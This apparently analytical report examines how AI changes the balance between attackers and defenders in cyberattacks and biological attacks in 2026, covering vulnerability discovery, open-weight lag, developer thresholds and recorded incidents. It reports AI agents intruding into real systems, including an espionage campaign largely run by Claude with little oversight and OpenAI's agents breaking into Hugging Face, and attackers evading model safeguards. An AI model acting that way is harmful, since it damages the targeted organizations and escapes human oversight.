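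Timing explains less of the gap in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public record of its open-source scanning, which listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Since early September, the record had grown by almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Not every finding was useful. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

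*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure of 217 fixes as the result of the whole project, which makes the project look worse than it was. The public record leaves out what partners fixed in their own code, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of recorded fixes. These figures suggest that the head start helped organizations with their own engineers far more than it helped volunteers.

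Attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the most useful flaws in time, or that most attackers did not yet have a comparable model.

### How soon others caught up

Other models could do parts of Mythos's work almost immediately. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap open-weight models the code that contained the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and they recovered much of the same analysis. This is much easier than searching a whole program, because someone had already found the relevant code. Fort works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, and argues that the system built around a model matters more than the model. AISLE's later record supports this to some extent, since it discovered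 six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl.

OpenAI took less than a month to nearly match Mythos Preview on a full simulated attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulation of a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. But GPT-5.5 was still a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its users and refuse requests.

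Open-weight models matter more for the adaptation window, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a copy that runs on an attacker's own computer. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws through practice. Z.ai judged the model so capable that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. On a benchmark of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

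That single score understates the gap. The best recent estimate of the lag comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which on October 16, 2026 put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index that combines several cyber tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

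Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and different models, so their results don't necessarily mean that the gap first narrowed and then widened. AISI found that an older Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on short tasks and up to seven months behind on long simulated attacks. The lag could therefore be longer for capabilities used in long attacks than for those used to answer a single question. AISI also warned that open-weight developers might take longer to match the large jumps of April 2026 than they took to match earlier progress.

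#### Distillation

Distillation shortens the lag. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's creators may have spent heavily on experiments and on letting it learn by trial and error, but the developer copies some of that skill for little more than the price of the answers and a training run.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved about 73% of the problems on a mathematics competition test, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a competitor can use the same method on any model whose answers it can collect.

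Distillation requires access to those answers, so keeping Mythos Preview within a small group should have made it harder to copy as well as harder to misuse. A public model that refuses to write attacks also gives a follower fewer examples of them. The follower's model can still gain general programming and reasoning skill from ordinary answers, and a developer can improve its model's hacking in other ways, as Z.ai did with practice tasks. The lag for particular skills could also grow if developers removed hazardous material from the training data for open-weight models.

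### Whether defenders win in the end

Timothée Chauvin, a researcher who worked with Epoch AI on an assessment of Mythos, argued in 2026 that AI will eventually favor defenders in the search for software flaws, but that 2026 and 2027 will be dangerous. In effect, Chauvin expects software to pass the turning point in the vulnerability formula. Human experts are so scarce that attackers and defenders have examined only a small part of the world's software, but AI makes it possible to search nearly all of it, including new code before its release.

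Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. In the ten-flaw example, if both sides find 7.5 flaws, the attacker expects to have about 1.9 that the defender missed, down from a peak of 2.5 when each side finds five. The danger is that fixing lags behind finding. If the defender has found 7.5 flaws but users have installed a patch for only one, the attacker expects to have 6.75 usable flaws.

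The estimate of 70–80% is a personal judgment, and the results from Firefox are a reason to doubt it. Chauvin thinks Mythos found so many flaws partly because nobody had searched most of that code with AI. But Mozilla had already searched Firefox with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview then found more than ten times as many flaws. The next model might bring a similar increase. However, Mozilla also greatly improved its methods for using the models in those months, so the better model may explain only part of the increase. The clearest test would be to run each new model on code that an earlier one had searched thoroughly. If Chauvin is right, severe findings should fall steeply.

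#### Patches as a source of danger

Evidence for the dangerous transition is stronger, because AI can already turn patches into attacks. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview produced working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had done this for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet delivered to users, so even people who install every update on the day it arrives were exposed for a time.

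Chauvin adds that attackers have ignored most serious flaws because they lacked the time to exploit them. About 4,000 flaws received a "critical" rating in 2025, while the US government added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Some critical flaws are probably hard to exploit in practice, but AI could let attackers exploit many of the rest.

IAPS cites a fall in the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation, from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The trend is probably real, but the figure exaggerates it because recent averages include only the flaws that attackers exploited quickly. A flaw disclosed in April 2026 and first exploited in 2027, for example, can't be in the average yet.

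#### The case for a lasting attacker's advantage

IAPS is more pessimistic than Chauvin. It thinks the main risk is that defenders cannot keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer barriers to doing so. It cites a survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. Some old equipment no longer gets patches at all.

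The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the same disagreement over open-weight models. Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, says that open models can fend off millions of attacks, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way an extortion gang can. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* takes the opposite view, that defenders can finally win "decisively."

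Most of this disagreement arises because Mozilla looks at browsers and Papadatos looks at hospitals. Chauvin is also optimistic only about the discovery of flaws. He expects AI agents that break into live networks to strongly favor attackers, perhaps for a long time, and thinks they could make cybercrime ten or more times as costly for vulnerable people.

Under the formula, a future that is safe for most targets can still be worse on average. Before AI, with an effort of 1 on each side, attackers have about 0.9 usable flaws per target. In the long run, both sides find all ten flaws in each target. Attackers can then use all ten against any target that is never patched and none against the rest. If 20% of targets are never patched, the average is two usable flaws per target, more than twice the original number. The average exceeds 0.9 whenever more than about 9% of targets are never patched.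 Whether severe harm becomes more likely depends on what those targets are, since a neglected office printer matters less than the controls of a water plant.

### What to estimate

The length of the adaptation window depends on the attacker. For criminals who can rent powerful computers, the lag of open-weight models suggests a window of six to seven months in late 2026, and Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The window is probably longer for people who must run a model at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year. There may be no window at all if an attacker steals the model or gets past its safeguards. An analyst should also measure the window from when the defenders in question receive the capability, which may be well after the developer announces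 it.

The time defenders need runs from the start of the search until most affected machines have the patch. This is best estimated separately for each kind of target. Two weeks is a reasonable estimate for writing an open-source patch once the maintainers start work, but many reports wait in a queue first, and installing the patch may take far longer than either the wait or the writing.

The share of targets that are never fixed includes equipment its manufacturer no longer supports, software that no one maintains, and systems at organizations that don't know what they own. A survey of how often people patch will miss many of these, because people don't report machines they have forgotten. Internet scans for old software versions give a better lower limit on the share, although they can't reach machines inside private networks.

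Suppose the window is six months. Out of 1,000 organizations, 600 need two months to protect themselves, 300 need 14 months, and 100 never do. When the window closes, attackers can reach 400 organizations, and eight months later they can still reach 100. Extending the window by three months would reduce the exposure of the 300 slower organizations from eight months to five. Halving the time they need to protect themselves would reduce it to one month. Neither change would protect the last 100, which would stay exposed until someone replaced or disconnected their equipment.

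## Applying the steps to biological attack

The steps for judging cyberattack also work for biological attack, but many of the answers differ. Suppose individuals or small groups deliberately spread a disease that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, the threshold in California's SB 53. State programs need a separate estimate because they already have laboratories and trained staff. Contagious diseases also need a separate estimate from noncontagious ones because they can spread beyond the people the attack reaches directly and could cause a pandemic.

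### What has limited such attacks

Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and often can't fully explain it. A beginner can follow written instructions closely and still fail without knowing why. A failed experiment may set the work back by weeks, whereas a hacker can try again within seconds. The work also requires a laboratory, which costs money and gives colleagues and neighbors a chance to notice something odd.

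Attackers can also fall ill before they harm anyone else, and a contagious disease could reach their own families and supporters. These risks should deter a group that claims to fight for a particular people, but not someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. Because of the taboo on biological weapons, which treaties reinforce, few people consider using them, and those who do have trouble finding help.

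Money and intent have not been enough to overcome these barriers. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, had hundreds of millions of dollars and members with scientific training. It tried for years to make biological weapons, but its attempts caused no known deaths. RAND (2024) attributes the failure to a lack of understanding and suggests that AI might quickly fill such gaps. The case is therefore better evidence of how strong the barriers were in the 1990s than of how strong they are now.

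### What AI adds to attackers

AI models know a great deal of biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. They also cite a 2025 trial by Anthropic, in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on stand-in tasks for weapons development. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices showed no significant gain from using AI. People who already have practical skill may therefore benefit the most, although researchers still disagree about whether AI helps experts or novices more.

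Better evidence is hard to collect. A trial that came too close to real weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers use harmless tasks that resemble parts of that work. Developers and governments also withhold some results because publishing them might help attackers. Anyone who sees only the public evidence may therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

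Besides chatbots, scientists use specialized AI tools that learn from biological data and can predict or design biological molecules. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about 14% of the best-performing tools both had high misuse potential and were free for anyone to copy. Another survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Using these tools well once required considerable training, but AI agents can now operate some of them for a user.

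AI does less to hide a biological attacker than to hide a hacker, because much of a biological attack still requires physical work. AI companies' records can also reveal suspicious research. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the work voluntarily, and Gounder objects that no law required it to. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so the cases do not establish that anyone planned an attack.

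### What developers have concluded

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In the chain of factors, CB-1 mainly concerns the share of motivated people who are able to act. CB-2 also concerns the damage per attack, since existing defenses may not work against a novel weapon.

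Other companies set similar thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability, although it lacked definitive evidence of this. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company added protections. Both companies acted as a precaution, so crossing a threshold does not always mean that a test has demonstrated the capability.

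Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, whose safety report it published in September 2026, as having reached CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its approach, lists the protections Anthropic applied when it judged that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed that threshold. Filters check conversations as they happen, and only approved users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, looks for signs of misuse, and guards against theft of the model.

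A model that crossed CB-2 would need protections that could stop a well-funded team of experts, who would be better than a novice at evading filters or stealing the model. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to have reached only CB-1 but introduced measures against the risks associated with both thresholds. The article proposes adding warning levels between the two, based on which obstacles to weapons development a model removes. These levels would make it clearer why a company acts before a model crosses the higher threshold.

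Anthropic's judgments about CB-2 have been close. In its safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision "much less clear" than for previous models and said that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, but with "some uncertainty." In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so judgments made before that update may not be quite comparable with the one in November.

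The tests of Mythos 5.2 show why the decision is difficult. In results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), teams that included specialists used the model on two harmless scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

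The model therefore seems to save experts a lot of time but not yet to supply the judgment needed for a new design. The estimate of time saved is uncertain because it depends on what graders and participants believed would have happened without AI. A control group would give a better estimate but would double the number of scarce experts needed.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes the dependence on labor-intensive tests and notes that the newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Slow tests are a particular problem when a company releases a new model every few months. Automated tests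 are faster and easier to repeat, but models can outgrow them just as quickly.

Safeguards also hinder medical research. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical researchers must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It still blocked requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, which also produce vaccines and antidotes, so researchers working on defense depend heavily on the approval process.

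These thresholds don't bind companies that release open-weight models, and users can remove most safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found it ten times as effective against later tampering as defenses added after training. However, it may also weaken the model's useful knowledge of biology.

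### Defense, stage by stage

#### Control of materials

Sellers of sensitive biological materials can check what customers order and who they are. AI can make these checks faster and may recognize dangerous orders that are not on any list. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported a weakness in sellers' screening software. The researchers had told the software's makers before publishing, and the corrected programs caught about 97% of the test cases most likely to be dangerous. Makers of screening software can find and patch flaws, as makers of other software do.

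The patch helps only where sellers use the software and someone investigates the orders it flags. Gounder argues that American rules on screening and risky research still have gaps. A law can close such a gap for every seller in a country at once, but laws take time to pass and don't apply abroad.

Governments can also control access to data. Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that drug companies already restrict many of their tools and datasets, so those from universities and research institutes are a greater concern. Guerra suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the data most open to misuse. This could slow research, and it wouldn't secure data that people have already copied.

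#### Outbreak detection

The earlier health officials discover a contagious disease, the fewer people they have to treat or isolate. Suppose ten people catch a disease and the number of cases doubles every five days. If officials detect the outbreak after 20 days instead of 30, they face 160 cases instead of 640.

AI can search hospital records and genetic data from wastewater for unusual patterns. *Bioweapons*, a survey of the field, describes the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for any suspicious genetic material instead of testing for known diseases one at a time. This could reveal a new threat before doctors recognize it. But people still have to collect the samples, so better analysis doesn't help a city that doesn't sample its wastewater.

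Human institutions also cause delays. A widely used target gives countries seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to complete the first response. A 2023 study of 41 health emergencies in five countries found that 54% met the time limit for detection, but only 27% met all three limits. AI might considerably increase the share detected on time. It would do less to increase the share that met all three limits if a laboratory had no staff to confirm a result, or a government feared the economic cost of announcing an outbreak.

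#### Protective equipment and building air

Masks and clean air work against new airborne diseases as well as known ones, because nobody has to identify the disease first. AI can help design better equipment and predict where hospitals will run short, but factories still have to make the equipment. In March 2020, the US national stockpile held only about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe, year-long pandemic would require. Reusable respirators would reduce the problem, because one can replace many disposable masks, but people need to have them before an emergency.

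Better ventilation and filters remove germs from indoor air, and some ultraviolet lamps kill them. Even a partial improvement can help greatly against a contagious disease. If each patient infects two others, one case leads to 32 new cases in the fifth round of infections. If cleaner air cuts the number each patient infects by a quarter, to 1.5, the fifth round has only about eight new cases. Cutting that number by half, to one, would stop the outbreak from growing.

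*Bioweapons* reports that far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can be used in occupied rooms, inactivates more than 95% of airborne germs. Real buildings are harder to protect than this figure suggests. A randomized trial of germicidal lamps in Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found no significant reduction in infections per study period, although total infections over the whole trial were about 12% lower. Residents can still infect each other at close range or in rooms without lamps. AI can help engineers decide where to install equipment, but electricians have to install it and owners have to pay for it, usually without knowing whether an attack will happen.

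#### Vaccines and drugs

AI can propose vaccines and drugs much faster than scientists working alone, but design was already a small part of the delay. In 2020, scientists designed Covid vaccines within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. The first authorization of a vaccine that had completed a large trial came 326 days after the sequence was published. If AI had saved five days of design work, the wait would still have been 321 days.

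Trials took most of that time. The two leading American trials enrolled about 30,000 and 44,000 people, and researchers had to wait until enough of them caught the disease to show whether the vaccines worked. AI can help choose sites and analyze the data, but it can't make infections or side effects appear sooner. A better design may still save time if it means fewer candidates fail.

CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of obtaining a virus's genetic sequence. It hopes to do this mainly by developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance and by keeping trial sites and factories ready to start. AI could help produce more and better prototypes, but a completely new threat might not resemble any of them.

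A vaccine then has to reach people. By the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid vaccinations, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Yet researchers estimated that the vaccines had already prevented at least 14 million deaths worldwide. A slow defense can therefore save many lives in a long pandemic, but it would do little against an attack with a noncontagious agent that was over within days, when medicines already in stock matter more.

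Preparedness may also deter attacks. Axios reports that RAND's August 2026 plan presents it partly as a deterrent, since an attacker has less to gain if a country can contain the disease quickly. Deterrence should work best on states and groups with a definite aim, and less well on someone who would be satisfied with a few dozen deaths.

### Does offense have the advantage?

According to Bengio and colleagues, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster, RAND, August 2025) suggests that offense currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage. The study covers broad differences between attack and defense, which the researchers call "high-level asymmetries," so it is better evidence about the structure of the problem than about the probability or size of an attack.

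An attacker can choose one threat and when to use it, while defenders have to prepare for many threats all the time. A vaccine must be safe for millions of healthy people and pass long trials, but a weapon doesn't have to meet such requirements. Defense also needs cooperation from governments, companies and the public, any of which can cause delay. AI could increase the attacker's advantage if it speeds up research on both sides, because research is a larger share of the attacker's task than of the defender's.

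RAND's 2024 report puts the cost of recreating a dangerous virus in a university laboratory at as little as $100,000 and the cost of developing a complex vaccine at more than $1 billion, a ratio of 10,000 to one. But the lower figure assumes that the laboratory already has its building, equipment and expert staff, and it leaves out failed attempts and the risk of arrest. The vaccine, once developed, can protect billions of people and may also help against natural outbreaks.

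The strongest argument against offense having the advantage is that defenders don't need a separate cure for each threat. Clean air, good masks and early detection work against many diseases at once, including ones nobody has yet imagined. These measures make a whole route of infection less useful, which is closer to fixing a vulnerability than monitoring it. Defenders also don't need to protect everyone. Fully protecting a random half of the population is enough to stop an outbreak of a contagious disease from growing if each patient infects two people, and three-quarters is enough if each infects four.

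Some people think offense has the advantage today but could lose it. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that biology has "an asymmetry between attack and defense" but that future technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defense. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* argues for steering innovation so that defensive technologies advance faster than those that make attacks easier. This view is convincing about what defenders could build, but few buildings or households have such defenses now.

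Even if offense has the advantage, attacks may be unlikely, because very few people both want to spread disease and can do it. The RAND plan's lead author told Axios that AI has not yet crossed the most dangerous thresholds. Judging by the public evidence, AI has probably shifted the balance toward attackers who already have scientific training, and somewhat less toward novices. It has also improved the design of defenses, but trials, manufacturing and work on buildings have not sped up nearly as much.

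### How biology differs from software

The comparison with software depends on four properties.

| Property | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Can people fix the weakness? | Usually, by removing the flaw | Only partly, by reducing exposure or building immunity |
| How fast does a fix spread? | Days for a browser, years or never for old machines | Months for a vaccine, years for building air |
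| Does the harm spread by itself? | Only in some attacks | Yes, if the disease is contagious |
| Can people reverse the harm? | Often, from backups | They can end an outbreak but not undo deaths |

Finding every flaw is less likely to let defenders win in biology than in software, because nobody can rewrite the human body to remove a flaw, and immunity may fade or fail against a new variant. If both sides get better at searching, they might find more threats than anyone could make vaccines for. Publishing a weakness can therefore be more dangerous than in software, where a patch may be ready the same day.

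A head start is more useful when defenders can make fixes quickly. In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag by six to seven months, which is long enough to patch a browser many times. A similar lag in biology would be shorter than the 326 days that the first Covid vaccine took, and far shorter than the time needed to improve most buildings. Defenders who start only when a dangerous model appears would probably finish after attackers had a comparable one.

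Some cyberattacks also spread by themselves. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. But administrators can disconnect a computer and reinstall its software, while isolating people is slower and harms them. Early detection is especially valuable against attacks that spread by themselves. If cases double every five days, finding each outbreak five days sooner would halve the number of people infected when the response begins. That could roughly cancel the increase in harm if AI doubled the number of deliberate outbreaks.

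It is reasonable to strengthen biological defenses on weaker evidence that AI helps attackers than one would demand for an ordinary cyber risk, because the harm is harder to reverse. Cyberattacks are frequent enough that defenders can learn from their mistakes, and most victims eventually recover. Biological attacks are so rare that a mistaken judgment might go unnoticed for years, and the first clear evidence of it could be a large number of deaths. The case for acting early is especially strong when the same defenses also protect people from natural disease.

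## Checking the judgment against recorded attacks

If AI has shifted the balance between attack and defense, the number or severity of attacks should change, so an analyst can check the judgment against recorded attacks. The check is fair only if the analyst writes down a forecast beforehand, including the kind of attack, the period, the source of the counts and the result that would prove the forecast wrong. Otherwise, something in almost any year will seem to confirm the judgment.

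The rarer an attack is, the longer this test takes. Suppose a country's hospitals suffer 100 successful extortion attacks a year. If the attacks are independent, chance will usually keep the yearly count between about 80 and 120, so a doubling to 200 would be obvious. But if an attack that happens on average once a century becomes ten times as common, there is still about a 50% chance of seeing none in the next seven years. Ordinary cyberattacks are common enough for yearly counts to reveal a large change, but most attacks that cause severe harm are too rare.

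### Attacks carried out with AI

Anthropic reported two of the best-documented cases. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from organizations in several countries and extort money from them. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described the espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, in which Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work of the intrusions with little human oversight. Neither case is known to have caused deaths or billion-dollar losses.

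*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives two later examples, both based on industry reports. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack and got into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. In June, investigators found a group using AI agents to test its malware against security products. The PaperCut campaign is another example from 2026.

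These cases show that both beginners and professionals use AI in real attacks, but not how many of those attacks would have happened without it. Counts of "AI-enabled" attacks don't show this either. Palmer's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found such attacks nearly doubled in a year. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks every year and the share that use AI rises from 10% to 20%, AI-enabled attacks double even though the total number of attacks stays the same.

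Definitions of AI involvement also vary widely. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found AI to be an operational component in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked between July and September 2026. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of attacks and the second is a share of reports, and a "link" to AI might be as slight as an email that a chatbot polished.

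Some break-ins by AI don't belong in the count. Martin notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, which showed that AI can attack a real company, but the break-in doesn't belong in the count because no human attacker had chosen the target.

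### A quiet summer and a busy October

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September the number of patches had reached a record, but nobody had observed a matching rise in attacks.

Figures published after the quarter ended look more worrying. The *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) from Beazley Security, an insurer-owned security company, counts 38% more ransomware incidents in July to September than in the previous three months. Among cases where investigators could tell how the attackers got in, the share that began with attackers exploiting a service exposed to the internet rose from 14% to 28%.

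For every 100 incidents in the earlier quarter, 14 began with an exploited service and 86 in other ways. If the shares apply to all cases, combining the two figures gives about 39 of the first kind and 99 of the second in the later quarter. On that assumption, attacks through exploited services nearly tripled, while all others rose by about 16%. We would expect this pattern if AI were helping criminals exploit software flaws, but a single serious flaw in a popular product can produce it without AI. In 2023 one gang used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organizations.

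The episode the security industry calls "Black October" began on October 21, when the cloud security company Wiz disclosed serious flaws it had found in PHP with the help of AI. PHP is a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. According to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026), attempts to exploit the flaws rose from thousands to millions within hours, and four European governments took some websites offline as a precaution. Many of the attempts may have been harmless. One security team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack programs, many of which didn't work, according to Sabin's *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (2026).

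On October 29 thieves took about $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. If stolen money counts as damage, the theft far exceeds the billion-dollar threshold in California's SB 53. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group, though North Korea denies involvement. Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reports that Binance replaced 98% of the missing assets from its own funds.

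AI's part in the theft is unclear. Global Rift cites the Atlantic Council, a think tank, which found no public evidence that the thieves used AI to break in. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said the thieves used AI to analyze some of the company's source code, cutting months of work to a day. He also said the theft "could have been prevented" and blamed complacency. North Korean hackers had used similar deception to steal $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025. Even if Zhao is right about the source code, AI may not account for the whole $6 billion, because the same group might have succeeded more slowly without it.

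The broadest evidence on October is a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, make technology or sell insurance. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports the results, and the table includes some of them.

| Company | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Five times as many calls from regular customers | Not stated |
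| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72% more | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | 60% more | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more, but no more severe ones | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more | October 2025 |
| Sophos | No change, but 23% more billable hours | October 2025 |
| Huntress | No change | October 2025 |

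Most companies saw a clear rise, but its size is uncertain. Sygnia turned away as many victims on October 29 as in the whole first half of the year. A victim who is turned away calls another company, so one attack can produce several requests for help. Counts of completed cases can instead be too low, because they stop growing once a company has no staff free. Neither count adjusts for companies gaining or losing customers.

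Harder cases may explain some of the strain. Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that investigations one consultant used to handle now need five to 20 people, and the Sophos figures also suggest more work per case. Some ransomware gangs had just returned from a summer lull, but that shouldn't affect comparisons with the previous October if the lull comes every year. The strain has continued, and Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports that Palo Alto's researchers warned that security teams will have to restructure to handle the workload.

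Rapid7's result is the most relevant to severe harm, because its total incidents rose while its severe incidents did not. But Rapid7 is only one company, and an incident can be severe for a client while causing far less than a billion dollars in damage.

Governments have published little that would settle the question. Canada said on November 30 that it had detected apparently AI-enabled activity on federal networks over several weeks, and ministers confirmed that the intruders had compromised some data. The government has not said who was responsible. Technology outages that month at large companies and American government agencies also raised suspicions, but nobody has shown that any of them was an attack.

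### What could explain the record

At least five explanations could account for a summer with much stronger AI and no obvious surge in attacks. Each predicts something different about other data.

| Explanation | What we would also expect to see | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses are holding | More attempts, with a smaller share succeeding | Attempts and successes on a fixed group of networks |
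| Attackers adopt AI slowly | Little use of AI, even by skilled groups | Investigators' findings on tools, using one definition of AI use |
| Safeguards work | More attacks once open-weight models catch up | Which models attackers used, and how often developers blocked them |
| Attacks go unseen | Later discoveries of old intrusions | Thorough searches of randomly chosen networks |
| The delay is short | A rise within months of a new capability | Monthly counts by the date the attacker got in |

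Several of these could be true at once. A bank's defenses might hold while a spy sits unnoticed in a ministry, for example.

The experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) argue that established security controls can largely contain the threat. Rapid7's count of severe incidents stayed level, which fits that view but would fit equally well if the most capable attackers had not changed their methods yet. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing the number of attempted attacks.

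Rapid7 itself favors the explanation that attackers' use of AI agents lags behind the technology. Its vice president Christiaan Beek said in October that AI-driven discovery of flaws had exploded but that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized." In the cases Rapid7 documented, people still chose the targets and AI helped carry out the attacks. But its figures stop at the end of September, and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

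Safeguards probably stop some attackers, since developers close accounts and refuse requests, but Rapid7 found attackers who got around them. The October rise came within about two months of the release of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Epoch AI later used to turn Firefox patches into working attacks. This timing suggests that open-weight models may have contributed. If many of the October attackers used them, that would support the view that safeguards on closed models had been holding attackers back, but no published count shows which models they used.

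Undetected attacks are a larger problem for counts of spying than for counts of extortion, because an extortionist has to contact the victim. Rapid7's report for the third quarter of 2026 includes a set of North Korea-linked hacking tools that attackers had probably been using since early 2025. Counting attacks by the date of discovery would date that operation more than a year too late. It could also create a false surge in attacks if AI helped defenders find old intrusions.

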